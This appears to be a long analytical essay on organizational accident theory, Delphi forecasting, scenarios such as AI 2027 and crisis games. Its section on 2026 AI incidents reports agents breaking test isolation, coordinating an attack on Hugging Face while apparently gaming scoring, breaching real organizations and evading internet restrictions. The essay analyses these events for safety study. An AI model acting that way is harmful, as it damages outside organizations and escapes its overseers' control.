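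| Model | Why the blockade? | What prevents a nuclear attack? |
|---|---|---|
| I: rational choice | It served American aims best | Forces that can survive and retaliate |
| II: routine | The Air Force wrongly ruled out a small strike | Sound launch controls and alert procedures |
| III: bargaining | Kennedy's closest advisers united behind it | Officials who see no way to solve their problems by attacking |

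The last column is the most important for strategists. A secure second-strike capability deters a rational state, but Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though the admiral who planned the attack had warned that he had no confidence in a war lasting two or three years.

Some of RAND's own analysts shared these doubts. According to Augier and Marshall's *The fog of strategy*, James Schlesinger called the habit of treating a large organization as one rational person "perhaps the most eminent of the intellectual fallacies" in the debates. Schlesinger and Andrew Marshall tried to set up a department of organizational behavior at RAND, but it never opened.

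### Bendor and Hammond's criticism

Allison's work became a standard text in political science. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, objected that he had tested a very weak version of the rational actor. His Model I covers one decision at a single moment, leaves out uncertainty and includes almost nothing about how the other side will respond. Rational players can also get results that neither wants, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so a bad outcome does not show that routines or office politics caused it.

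They illustrate this with a game about spying on Cuba. If the United States always watches closely, the Soviets keep their missiles at home and the effort is wasted. If it relaxes, the Soviets send the missiles. Neither side can settle on a fixed policy, so each has to act unpredictably. A rational government would therefore leave some gaps in its surveillance, and a gap in September 1962 does not by itself count against Model I.

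They object to Model II because simple rules can produce very complicated behavior. For example, a rule might set each year's value at 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the previous year's value. Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.89, 0.37, 0.86, 0.44 and 0.91, and the values keep jumping about as if they were random. Organizations can also do better than the people in them. The Navy had several teams develop the same key part of the Polaris missile. If each of three teams has a 50 percent chance of finishing on time, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent.

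Critics find Model III too complicated to test, and they doubt that a president needs to bargain with people he can dismiss. Members of the ExCom may have wanted the same outcome but disagreed about how to achieve it. Later evidence supports the doubt about bargaining. On 27 October Kennedy had his brother tell the Soviet ambassador privately that American missiles would leave Turkey, and most of the ExCom did not know. Kennedy could hardly have done this if he had needed to bargain with them over his policy.

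The historian Barton Bernstein was also unconvinced by the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book. His *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that the revision neither explains the crisis nor solves some of the first edition's conceptual problems. Model II withstands these criticisms best. It may not predict much, but the quarrel over who should fly the U-2 is hard to explain as a single decision-maker's choice.

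### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

Allison portrayed organizations as slow and clumsy, and the sociologist Charles Perrow asked whether some can be safe at all. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that systems are prone to disaster when they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but has plenty of slack, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, so Perrow expected it to have a serious accident eventually, however careful its operators were. He called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from how the system is built.

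A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organizations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. Aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers do dangerous work every day with very few disasters. The group attributed this to leaders who put safety first, train people hard, keep backups for anything that might fail and learn from mistakes. Scholars call those who hold this view the high-reliability school.

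The two schools disagree most clearly about backups. If two safety devices each fail 1 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail at once only 0.01 percent of the time. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a shared power supply, both fail about 0.1 percent of the time, ten times as often. The 88 percent in the Polaris example depends on independence in the same way. Backups also add parts, which makes a system harder to understand, and they can encourage people to take more risks.

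### Sagan's study of American nuclear forces

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear arsenal to test the two schools. It was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since the military had strict discipline, ample money and strong incentives to avoid an accident. No American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan searched formerly classified archives for near misses that few outsiders knew about and compared what he found with each school's predictions.

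Several of his cases come from the missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were ready to go when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

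The next day the Air Force test-fired an Atlas missile over the Pacific from a base in California where crews had fitted other missiles with nuclear warheads. Arms Control Wonk (2010) notes that the flight was planned and approved in advance. It raises two possibilities, that the base commander failed to see how the launch might look or that he wanted to send Moscow a message. Allison's Model II makes the first plausible, because nobody had told the test range to stop. Fortunately, the Soviets had no warning satellite in orbit that could have detected the launch.

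On 28 October radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. The warning reached the air defense command, which realized the mistake when nothing exploded.

A similar mistake happened in November 1979, when data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live warning screens. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The Air Force then moved such tests to a separate site. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines. To show that the lines worked, the computers constantly sent test messages that looked like attack warnings but reported zero missiles.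 The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

In several of these cases, a test or a safety measure caused the danger. The 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, could have been a more serious example. The plane was carrying four hydrogen bombs while its crew monitored the Thule warning radar, as a backup in case the radar went silent. If the plane had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders might have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun. The locks Kennedy had ordered for nuclear weapons would not have helped, because they cannot prevent a misled president from giving a valid order.

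Sagan concluded that backups, discipline and learning had not made the arsenal safe. *Limits of safety* (1995), the abstract of a conference paper, attributes this to extra safety devices that often create hidden ways for several things to fail at once, failures that spread quickly, and officials who learn too little from near misses because they have their own interests to protect. Sagan expected a serious accident eventually unless the arsenal changed radically.

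La Porte objected that Sagan had made a straw man of the high-reliability school, which had studied how some organizations avoid accidents but had never claimed that every organization could. The absence of an accidental nuclear war also fits poorly with Sagan's argument. People stopped the fighters and checked the radars, as the high-reliability school would expect. But they were often the last safeguard left, and it is risky to count on them every time.

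### How small risks add up

A small annual risk can become large over many years. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 45 years, roughly the length of the Cold War, is 0.99⁴⁵, or about 64 percent, which leaves about a 36 percent chance of at least one. At 0.1 percent a year, that chance would be about 4 percent, and at 3 percent a year, about 75 percent.

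We can't tell from the historical record which of these rates is right. Even at 3 percent a year, the world had about a one in four chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war. Only rates above about 6 percent a year would make 45 years without one surprising. The rate surely varied, too. Kennedy put the chance of war during the missile crisis between one in three and even. If he was right, the two weeks of the crisis carried about as much risk as 45 years at 1 percent a year.

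Near misses give a little more information. If there were 20 serious false alarms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to war, the total risk was about 2 percent. If each had a 1 in 20 chance, the total risk was about 64 percent. Historians can count the alarms in the archives, but they can't learn there how likely the remaining barriers were to fail. A near miss proves that a particular path to disaster exists and that some of the barriers on it have failed, but not that disaster was close. The number of near misses is also a misleading measure of danger, because an organization that looks hard for them will find more.

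### Have wars begun by accident?

Some historians think that strategists worried too much about accidents. A 1961 panel led by Schelling treated surprise attack, accidental war and miscalculation as the whole problem of general war. Gavin finds little evidence that accidents or uncontrolled escalation have been the main cause of wars in the modern age. Marc Trachtenberg and Kori Schake have made similar arguments. In a 2023 paper, Schake calls accidental war an "exculpating myth". Leaders have an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, since it spares them from having to defend a decision.

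The dispute centers on July 1914. In the version the early strategists learned, European armies had such rigid timetables that once one country mobilized the others had to follow, and nobody could stop the war. Allison used the same story to illustrate Model II, arguing that the Russian army could mobilize fully or not at all, so the tsar chose war without knowing it. Gavin replies that most historians now see the war as the result of deliberate political choices. Trachtenberg thinks strategists should have asked what governments could have done politically, during the crisis and in the years before it. Gavin also cites some contrary evidence from Andrew Szarejko, who looked for accidental wars in the American campaigns against Native Americans.

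Pearl Harbor shows how both sides can be partly right. By late 1941 the United States had made demands on Japan that both governments knew would probably lead to war, so the war was a result of politics, not an accident. But although Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, had a war warning and reports that Japanese diplomats were burning their papers, his ships were still in harbor, following the same routine as the day before. That routine explains why the war began with the loss of so many American ships.

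The historians' reply is a strong argument against the claim that weapons cause wars by themselves. It is a weaker guide to the danger of nuclear weapons, because a false report in 1914 could not lead to the destruction of a country within an hour. Good relations make false alarms less dangerous, even if they don't make them less common. In 1979, officers had good reason to doubt a warning of sudden Soviet attack, because political events gave no sign of one. The same warning would have been much easier to believe in October 1962.

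### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies have had several accidents of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

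Model I is nearly useless here, because OpenAI gained nothing from attacking Hugging Face and did not decide to do it. Perrow's theory fits better, because the agents interacted in a way nobody had planned and the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. The failure of isolation also resembles the common cause that disables two safety devices. One misbehaving agent among 1,200 is a small problem if the agents are separate, but once they can communicate, one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others.

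The comparison is limited because an agent trying to get a high score may look for ways around a safety system, which a faulty valve doesn't do. Engineers therefore can't estimate the agent's failure rate as they would for a machine part. The barriers may also fail together, because the same agent is testing all of them.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). As in 1962 and 1979, tests affected the real world. Companies run such tests to find out how dangerous their models are, so stopping them altogether would prevent these accidents but make dangerous models harder to identify.

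Using outside contractors makes this kind of mistake more likely. If one firm builds a test and another supplies the model, each may assume that the other has checked whether the test can reach the internet. The U-2 case was different, because the CIA and the Air Force delayed the flight by both wanting the job. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations, which suggests that it saw a problem with this arrangement.

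Reporting was slow as well. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out. The report that an AI agent had gained access to an Australian government portal also came late. Such delays are sometimes the result of a cover-up, but they can also come from routine. An engineer has to notice something odd, a security team has to decide that it matters, and lawyers have to work out whom to tell. The CIA agent's report from Cuba took nine days to reach headquarters, though nobody was trying to hide it. The two causes need different remedies, since penalties may discourage concealment but do little for a company that doesn't know what its agents have done.

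The companies did learn something. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. When an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models. The high-reliability school hopes for this kind of learning, though it came after a second, similar failure. It is too early to say whether the pauses fixed the underlying problem. A company that has reported no incidents may be safer than OpenAI and Anthropic, or it may not have looked for them.

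Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, had anticipated much of this in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even narrow AI applications were often opaque, closely networked and used under competitive pressure, so their failures could spread quickly and be hard to contain or even to detect in time. The accidents of July 2026 fit this description well, although they happened during tests and training, and Maas was mainly concerned with systems already in use.

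### When a laboratory is not one actor

Most theories of AI rivalry treat a company or a state as a single player. In the race model of 2013, each team chooses how safe to be. But a real company's managers can only choose a policy, which many people must carry out. Suppose managers who sincerely want complete safety order that every test be isolated, and engineers set up each test correctly 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 tests is open to the outside world is still about 63 percent.

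Accidents weaken any theory in which one side interprets the other's actions as messages. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes that states intend their sabotage and that rivals can tell what it means. But a break-in by a company's AI agents during a badly configured test could look like sabotage, and rivals could not tell from a government's denial whether it had ordered the break-in.

The rational actor model is still useful for explaining incentives, and a race model can show when the pressure to spend less time on checking tests is strongest, but it can't predict which check will fail or how long the company will take to notice. Bendor and Hammond point out that people who all want the same thing can still find it very hard to coordinate, which applies well to AI laboratories. A company can therefore have an accident even if it cares about safety, and its pledges don't prove that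 its next test will be safe. Allison advised predicting what an organization will do tomorrow from what it is doing today. For an AI company, that means finding out how it set up its last hundred tests.

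## Expert panels and scenarios, from Delphi to AI 2027

Allison advised predicting what an organization will do from what it is doing now, but this works only when there is something to observe. Planners who think about nuclear war or superintelligence have nothing comparable to observe, so they have to rely on judgment. RAND's analysts developed two ways of using judgment more carefully. Delphi polls experts anonymously in rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. A scenario is a detailed story of a possible future. Researchers now use both to think about AI, and the early examples are old enough to check against events.

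### Seven experts and the bombing of American industry

RAND's research on combining expert opinions began with horse races, because tipsters publish their forecasts every day and the results arrive within 24 hours. Theodore Gordon, a rocket engineer who later helped run the best-known Delphi study, recalls in *The Delphi Method* (2016) that the project sought a way to combine several tipsters' forecasts into one that was better than any single tipster's. He also criticizes simply putting experts in a room together, because the loudest person may win and people hesitate to abandon an opinion in front of their peers.

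In the early 1950s the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey asked seven experts to take the view of a Soviet planner and estimate how many Hiroshima-type bombs would give the Soviets an even chance of cutting American munitions output to a quarter of its expected level over two years. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. RAND kept the results secret for about ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published an abridged account in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

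The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. The researchers asked the experts for their reasons, passed on information and arguments anonymously, and asked again. By the last round, the answers ranged from 167 to 360, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest had fallen from 100 to about two.

Dalkey and Helmer showed that experts' estimates could start very far apart and move closer without the experts meeting, but not that the estimates had become more accurate, because no one ever tested them.

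### The forecast of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method to look up to fifty years ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 of them, including the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND employees or consultants.

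Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel first suggested inventions and discoveries, which Gordon and Helmer reduced to a list of 49. In the second round, each expert estimated how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. From these estimates, the researchers worked out the year by which each expert gave the item a 50 percent chance of arriving. They reported the median year and the range containing the middle half of the answers. If the panel disagreed widely about an item that seemed important, the researchers told the members what most of them thought, asked the dissenters for reasons and repeated the question, sometimes in new words.

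This table compares some of the median forecasts with what happened.

| Development | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | About right |
| Simple, cheap contraception | 1970 | About right |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | Forecasts improved, but "reliable" has no clear test |
| Power from controlled nuclear fusion | 1986 | No commercial plant yet |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | Not achieved |
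| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Not achieved |
| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 6.1 billion |

The panels also expected a permanent base on the Moon and manned flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a landing on Mars by 2000. The space experts agreed closely about the near future, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable of the space program. But the timetable depended on money, and the experts, who knew a lot about rockets, had no special knowledge of what Congress would fund. The United States stopped sending people to the Moon in 1972.

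Gordon later listed thirteen forecasts that were "on target" and five big misses. This tally is too generous, because he was judging his own study and ignored the forecast dates. For example, he counts automated translation as a success, but the 1964 report predicted that translating machines would improve world communication by 1984, when machine translation was still poor. RAND's own review, Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), is lighter in tone but more critical of the population forecast. The panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, and the world already had 7.8 billion when she wrote.

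Other Delphi studies had similar trouble. In *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 forecast to review it. Its predictions had been too optimistic, and many contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

Some of the 1964 answers were wrong in ways that scoring their dates would not reveal. Gordon and Helmer listed newspapers reproduced by a machine in the reader's home as a conceivable feature of the year 2100, but people stopped needing paper copies long before then. Evans (2017), in *Asking the wrong questions*, compares such forecasts to 1950s science fiction in which starship passengers queue for paper tickets. He thinks that when technology changes fundamentally, people tend to make predictions about the wrong things. Gordon and Helmer had acknowledged this limit, writing that a study like theirs could not hope to find the unexpected breakthroughs,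 only to narrow down the dates of things that experts could already extrapolate from the present.

The panel on war is harder to score. Its members put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10 percent. No such war came, but that would have been the likely result even if the true chance had been 30 percent. As for how a war might start, they gave 45 percent to an escalating political crisis, 37 percent to a small war that grew, 11 percent to inadvertence, and only 7 percent to a surprise attack out of the blue, the danger RAND's analysts had spent much of the previous decade studying.

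### Agreement and accuracy

Gordon and Helmer illustrated their method with, among other items, a forecast of when drugs to change people's personalities would be widely used. The panel's median date was 2050 in the second round and 2000 in the third. Before the fourth round, the researchers told the panel that the majority expected the drugs by 2000, and passed on a minority's reasons for expecting them later, which were that research had barely begun and the public might object. Although these were the only arguments given, the median moved 17 years earlier, to 1983.

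Gordon and Helmer had also reworded the question, and the panel's membership had changed, so conformity isn't the only possible explanation. They guessed that the clearer wording had narrowed the range of answers, but were even less sure why the median had moved.

Ten years later RAND published a much harsher judgment, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman 1974), which concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that researchers should replace it with properly tested questionnaires. This was a serious charge because Delphi's creators had for a time regarded it as a scientific method, according to a history by the sociologist Dayé (2018). In the book version, *Delphi Critique*, Sackman argued that the procedure produced "manipulated group suggestion" instead of real consensus. He also complained that Delphi researchers chose their experts unsystematically,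 and that experts and laymen usually gave indistinguishable answers.

Suppose three people estimate a number that is really 300, and they answer 50, 100 and 400. If they all move to the median, the disagreement disappears but the median stays at 100. Now suppose instead that the first two read the third person's reasons, find them convincing and move to 250 and 280. The median rises to 280. Delphi therefore helps only when the people who are wrong move further than the people who are right. The final spread of answers can't show whether this has happened, because it may be small in both cases.

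Experimenters can test this by asking questions with known answers. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that most of the convergence came between the first and second rounds. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) compared anonymous feedback with face-to-face discussion. Feedback made the group's estimates more accurate more often than not, while discussion tended to make them worse. Sackman knew of this work and still thought the method unproven.

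The evidence since then mostly favors Dalkey. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate individual answers in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties. They were more accurate than groups that met and talked in 5 studies and less accurate in 1, with 2 ties. So Sackman was too pessimistic about the procedure. But many of the experiments used students and factual questions whose answers the researchers could look up, so they are only weak evidence about forecasts fifty years ahead. Someone in a group may well know roughly the right answer to a factual question, but it is less clear that anyone in 1964 knew when fusion power would arrive.

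### Kahn's scenarios and *The Year 2000*

While forecasters ask what will happen and how likely it is, Herman Kahn would take a situation, such as a nuclear war that began in Berlin, and ask how it might come about step by step and what each side could do at each step to prevent it or make it worse. Time's *The Futurists* described this "scenario writing" as dramatizing alternative futures. A scenario had to be detailed enough to expose a gap in a plan, such as a president having to negotiate after the enemy has destroyed his communications, but it did not have to be likely. Schelling was complaining that too few people did this kind of work when he wrote in 1960 that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about accidental war.

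Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and moved from nuclear war to the future in general. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which described a "surprise-free" world, in which existing trends continued, and then variations on it. They did not claim that a surprise-free future was likely, and they wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future.

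*The Year 2000* also contained a list of a hundred inventions and advances, which the list's title called "very likely" by the end of the century. This looks very much like a prediction. Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list after the deadline for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight judges with scientific backgrounds rated each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and that an item counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 items met that standard.

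The results varied widely across the nine fields into which Albright sorted the list, which included health, defense, aerospace and the environment. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while in every other field about half or fewer were. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. The worst included human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defense. Albright's explanation is that computing was already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, so a forecaster who extended the trend would do well.

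It is hard to say whether 45 percent is a good score, because nobody asked other experts about the same items in 1967. Some items were also vague, and the judges disagreed about them. But Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. They added a second list of 25 "less likely" items, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, odds of five to one, implies a probability of 83 percent, so Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given the items on the main list a higher probability than that. If so, they expected well over 80 successes and got about 45, which he calls extreme overconfidence. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of a general knowledge answer are usually right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

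Kahn could reply that the book offered a framework for speculation, as its subtitle says. That is a fair defense of the scenarios, but not of a list with "very likely" in its title.

### Surveys and panels on AI

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined forecast of 352 respondents gave an even chance by 2061. In 2022, the date was 2060. In 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 people responded, and the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

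Some of the shorter-term forecasts from 2016 can now be checked. The respondents expected that by 2026 AI would be able to write a high-school essay that would get a good grade, and language models could do this about three years before that. Only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task, and also when they would be able to carry out every occupation. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, because a machine that can do all the tasks in a job can presumably do the job. In 2023 the answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The 69-year gap between the two wordings is much larger than the changes from one survey to the next, so a reader who quotes only one date leaves out most of the uncertainty.

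These surveys have only one round and no feedback, which prevents respondents from conforming to each other but also from learning from each other. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) comes closer to Delphi's original purpose with a panel of AI experts that it questions repeatedly. It compares the experts with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), FRI reported that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Combining the experts' two forecasts gives a roughly 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

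It is too early to grade forecasts for that date, but the panel also makes forecasts about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), FRI says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Participants in an earlier FRI tournament also underestimated progress. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the AI experts put it at 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

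The experts did better than the superforecasters on that question, though 8.6 percent is still low. It is also easier for AI to pass a benchmark than to replace a profession, so people who underestimate its progress in mathematics are not necessarily wrong about when it will replace lawyers. Still, their errors are a reason to trust their longer-range forecasts less.

### Eight futures from RAND and one from AI 2027

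RAND's recent work on AGI is closer to Kahn's scenarios than to Delphi. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Barry Pavel and colleagues, 2025) describes eight possible futures. It uses assumption-based planning, a method RAND developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that events could overturn. They then look for early signs that an assumption is failing, and for actions that would protect it or limit the damage if it fails.

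A plan for American AI policy might assume, for example, that only a few organizations will be able to build AGI. In the futures where this holds, either the United States or China could gain a large advantage. If many countries and companies can build it, power may spread to smaller states and private groups. Pavel and colleagues concluded that the balance of power depends crucially on how centralized AGI development becomes. They did not say which of the eight futures is most likely, so events can't prove them wrong, and readers can judge the work only by whether it made someone notice a weak assumption.

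*AI 2027* is much easier to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. They drew on trends in AI performance and on tabletop games. In the story, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, speeds up AI research and leads to superintelligence by about the end of that year. China steals one of the company's models. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down, and a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power.

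The story reached people who rarely read RAND reports. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. For example, they had expected AI to solve 85 percent of a standard set of programming problems by the middle of 2025, but the best models at that time solved about 75 percent. If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive about three years after the scenario's publication instead of two, in the spring of 2028.

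Authors who grade themselves can be lenient about what counts as on track, but these two at least published a number that suggested their forecast was too fast. In December 2025 their group also released a new model that moved fully automated programming back by several years. Neither revision tests the most important claim in *AI 2027*, which is that progress speeds up sharply once AI does the research, because the scenario places that in 2027. Whether a forecast for 2025 was exactly right or a little early doesn't settle whether its predictions for later years, including the acceleration, are right.

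### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

Each detail an author adds makes a story less probable, because the new detail has to be true as well as everything before it. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each assumes that the earlier events have happened.

| Event | Chance of this event | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates programming by the end of 2027 | 30% | 30% |
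| It soon automates the rest of AI research | 60% | 18% |
| China steals the leading model | 50% | 9% |
| The US government takes control of the project | 50% | 4.5% |
| The AI secretly works against its developers | 40% | 1.8% |

Each step is plausible on its own, but the chance that all of them happen is less than one in fifty. Hitch used the same arithmetic to warn about plans built on ten guesses.

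People tend to feel the opposite, because details supply a reason for the ending. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviets would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely, since it includes the first, but the average estimate was 0.14 percent for the first and 0.47 percent for the second.

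Scenario writers can reply that AI 2027 did not present 2027 as the date to expect AGI. Kokotajlo's median date at the time of publication was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected AGI later. The group also published two endings and invited others to write competing scenarios. But the title contains a year, and many more people know the title than have read the notes on timing.

A better reply is that many different stories can have the same ending. If twenty mutually exclusive stories each have a 1.8 percent chance and all end with humans losing control of AI, the chance of that ending is 36 percent. A critic who shows that *AI 2027* is improbable has therefore not shown that the danger is small. *AI 2027* also can't show that the danger is large by telling one of these stories well.

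The problem is worse for policy. Protecting AI models from theft is a good idea if theft would do harm in most of the futures a government might face. One story in which China steals a model can't show that, however plausible it is. RAND's eight futures are better because a reader can look for precautions that are useful in six or seven of them. Hitch had recommended much the same test for military plans. But a set of stories vague enough to cover everything is less likely to get a vice president's attention, and nobody will ever be able to check how accurate it was.

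### Experts as forecasters of their own technology

AI surveys rest on the idea that people who build a technology know where it is going. The historical evidence for this is weak. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American forecasts from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the subject of the forecast. Forecasts about the effects of a technology, which are mostly what AI strategists want to know about, were significantly worse than forecasts about the technology itself.

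A researcher may know better than anyone what her laboratory can build next year, but how soon a technology comes into wide use also depends on prices, laws and what rivals do. The 1964 space panel, for example, misjudged funding. Experts may also have a stake in the answer, and people who think AGI is close have more reason to become AI researchers.

The errors run in both directions, though. The 1964 panels expected fusion power and a Mars landing too soon, while FRI's experts underestimated AI. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Adding ten years to every AI forecast to correct for past optimism would therefore be a mistake.

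Gordon and Helmer answered this objection by arguing that governments already plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead, and that every such plan contains somebody's guess about the future. If planners have to use intuition, they should at least collect it systematically from people who know the subject and have seen each other's reasons. This argument is convincing when the alternative is a casual guess, but less so when there is a trend to extend, as there was in computing in 1967. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

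On that evidence, the FRI panel's 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 deserves more trust than its median date of 2050. A measured trend may be a better guide to the date, if it continues. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Halstead, estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. But the trend can't show how long a task an AI must complete to count as AGI, so somebody still has to judge that.

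*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the 1970s, defends forecasting more broadly, arguing that forecasts are often inaccurate but can still separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" looks mostly avoidable. If researchers asked the same people both questions and showed them their two answers side by side, as they could in a Delphi panel, many would probably notice the conflict and change one answer. But asking the panel again is unlikely to settle whether AI research will speed up once AI does most of it.

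## Crisis games, from officials to language models

In a crisis game, players act as the governments and make the decisions that a scenario's author would otherwise make, so the organizers can't know in advance how the story will go. American officials played such games about Berlin and Vietnam in the 1960s. AI researchers now run them about superintelligence, and some have replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

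### How a political-military game works

According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), RAND developed these games in the 1950s, while its mathematicians and social scientists disagreed about how to study the effect of nuclear weapons on war and politics. Players of an ordinary wargame can use tables to work out how many tanks an attack destroys, but they can't look up how West Germany would respond to a Soviet ultimatum. The social scientists had people play the governments instead, while referees ruled on whether their moves were plausible.

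In 1960 Schelling worked out a version with Lincoln Bloomfield and Max Millikan of MIT, using an imaginary crisis in the Middle East. In August 1961, nine days after the East Germans began to close the border in Berlin, Paul Nitze proposed playing it with senior officials. *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (Nitze, 1961) called for a Blue team of four to act for the American government and a Red team of four to act for the Soviet government. A Control team would decide what other countries did, supply surprises, and write an opening scenario in which a military step was imminent or already under way.

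Red and Blue then each write a strategy without seeing the other's. Suppose Blue plans to send a convoy toward Berlin and to add tanks if Red blocks it, while Red plans to block the convoy but avoid shooting. Control can combine the two strategies and move the story forward to when the tanks arrive. It gives each team a different report, since American and Soviet intelligence would not have seen the same things, and the teams write new strategies. After four rounds, the teams read each other's papers, judge separately how the crisis would have ended, and meet to discuss it.

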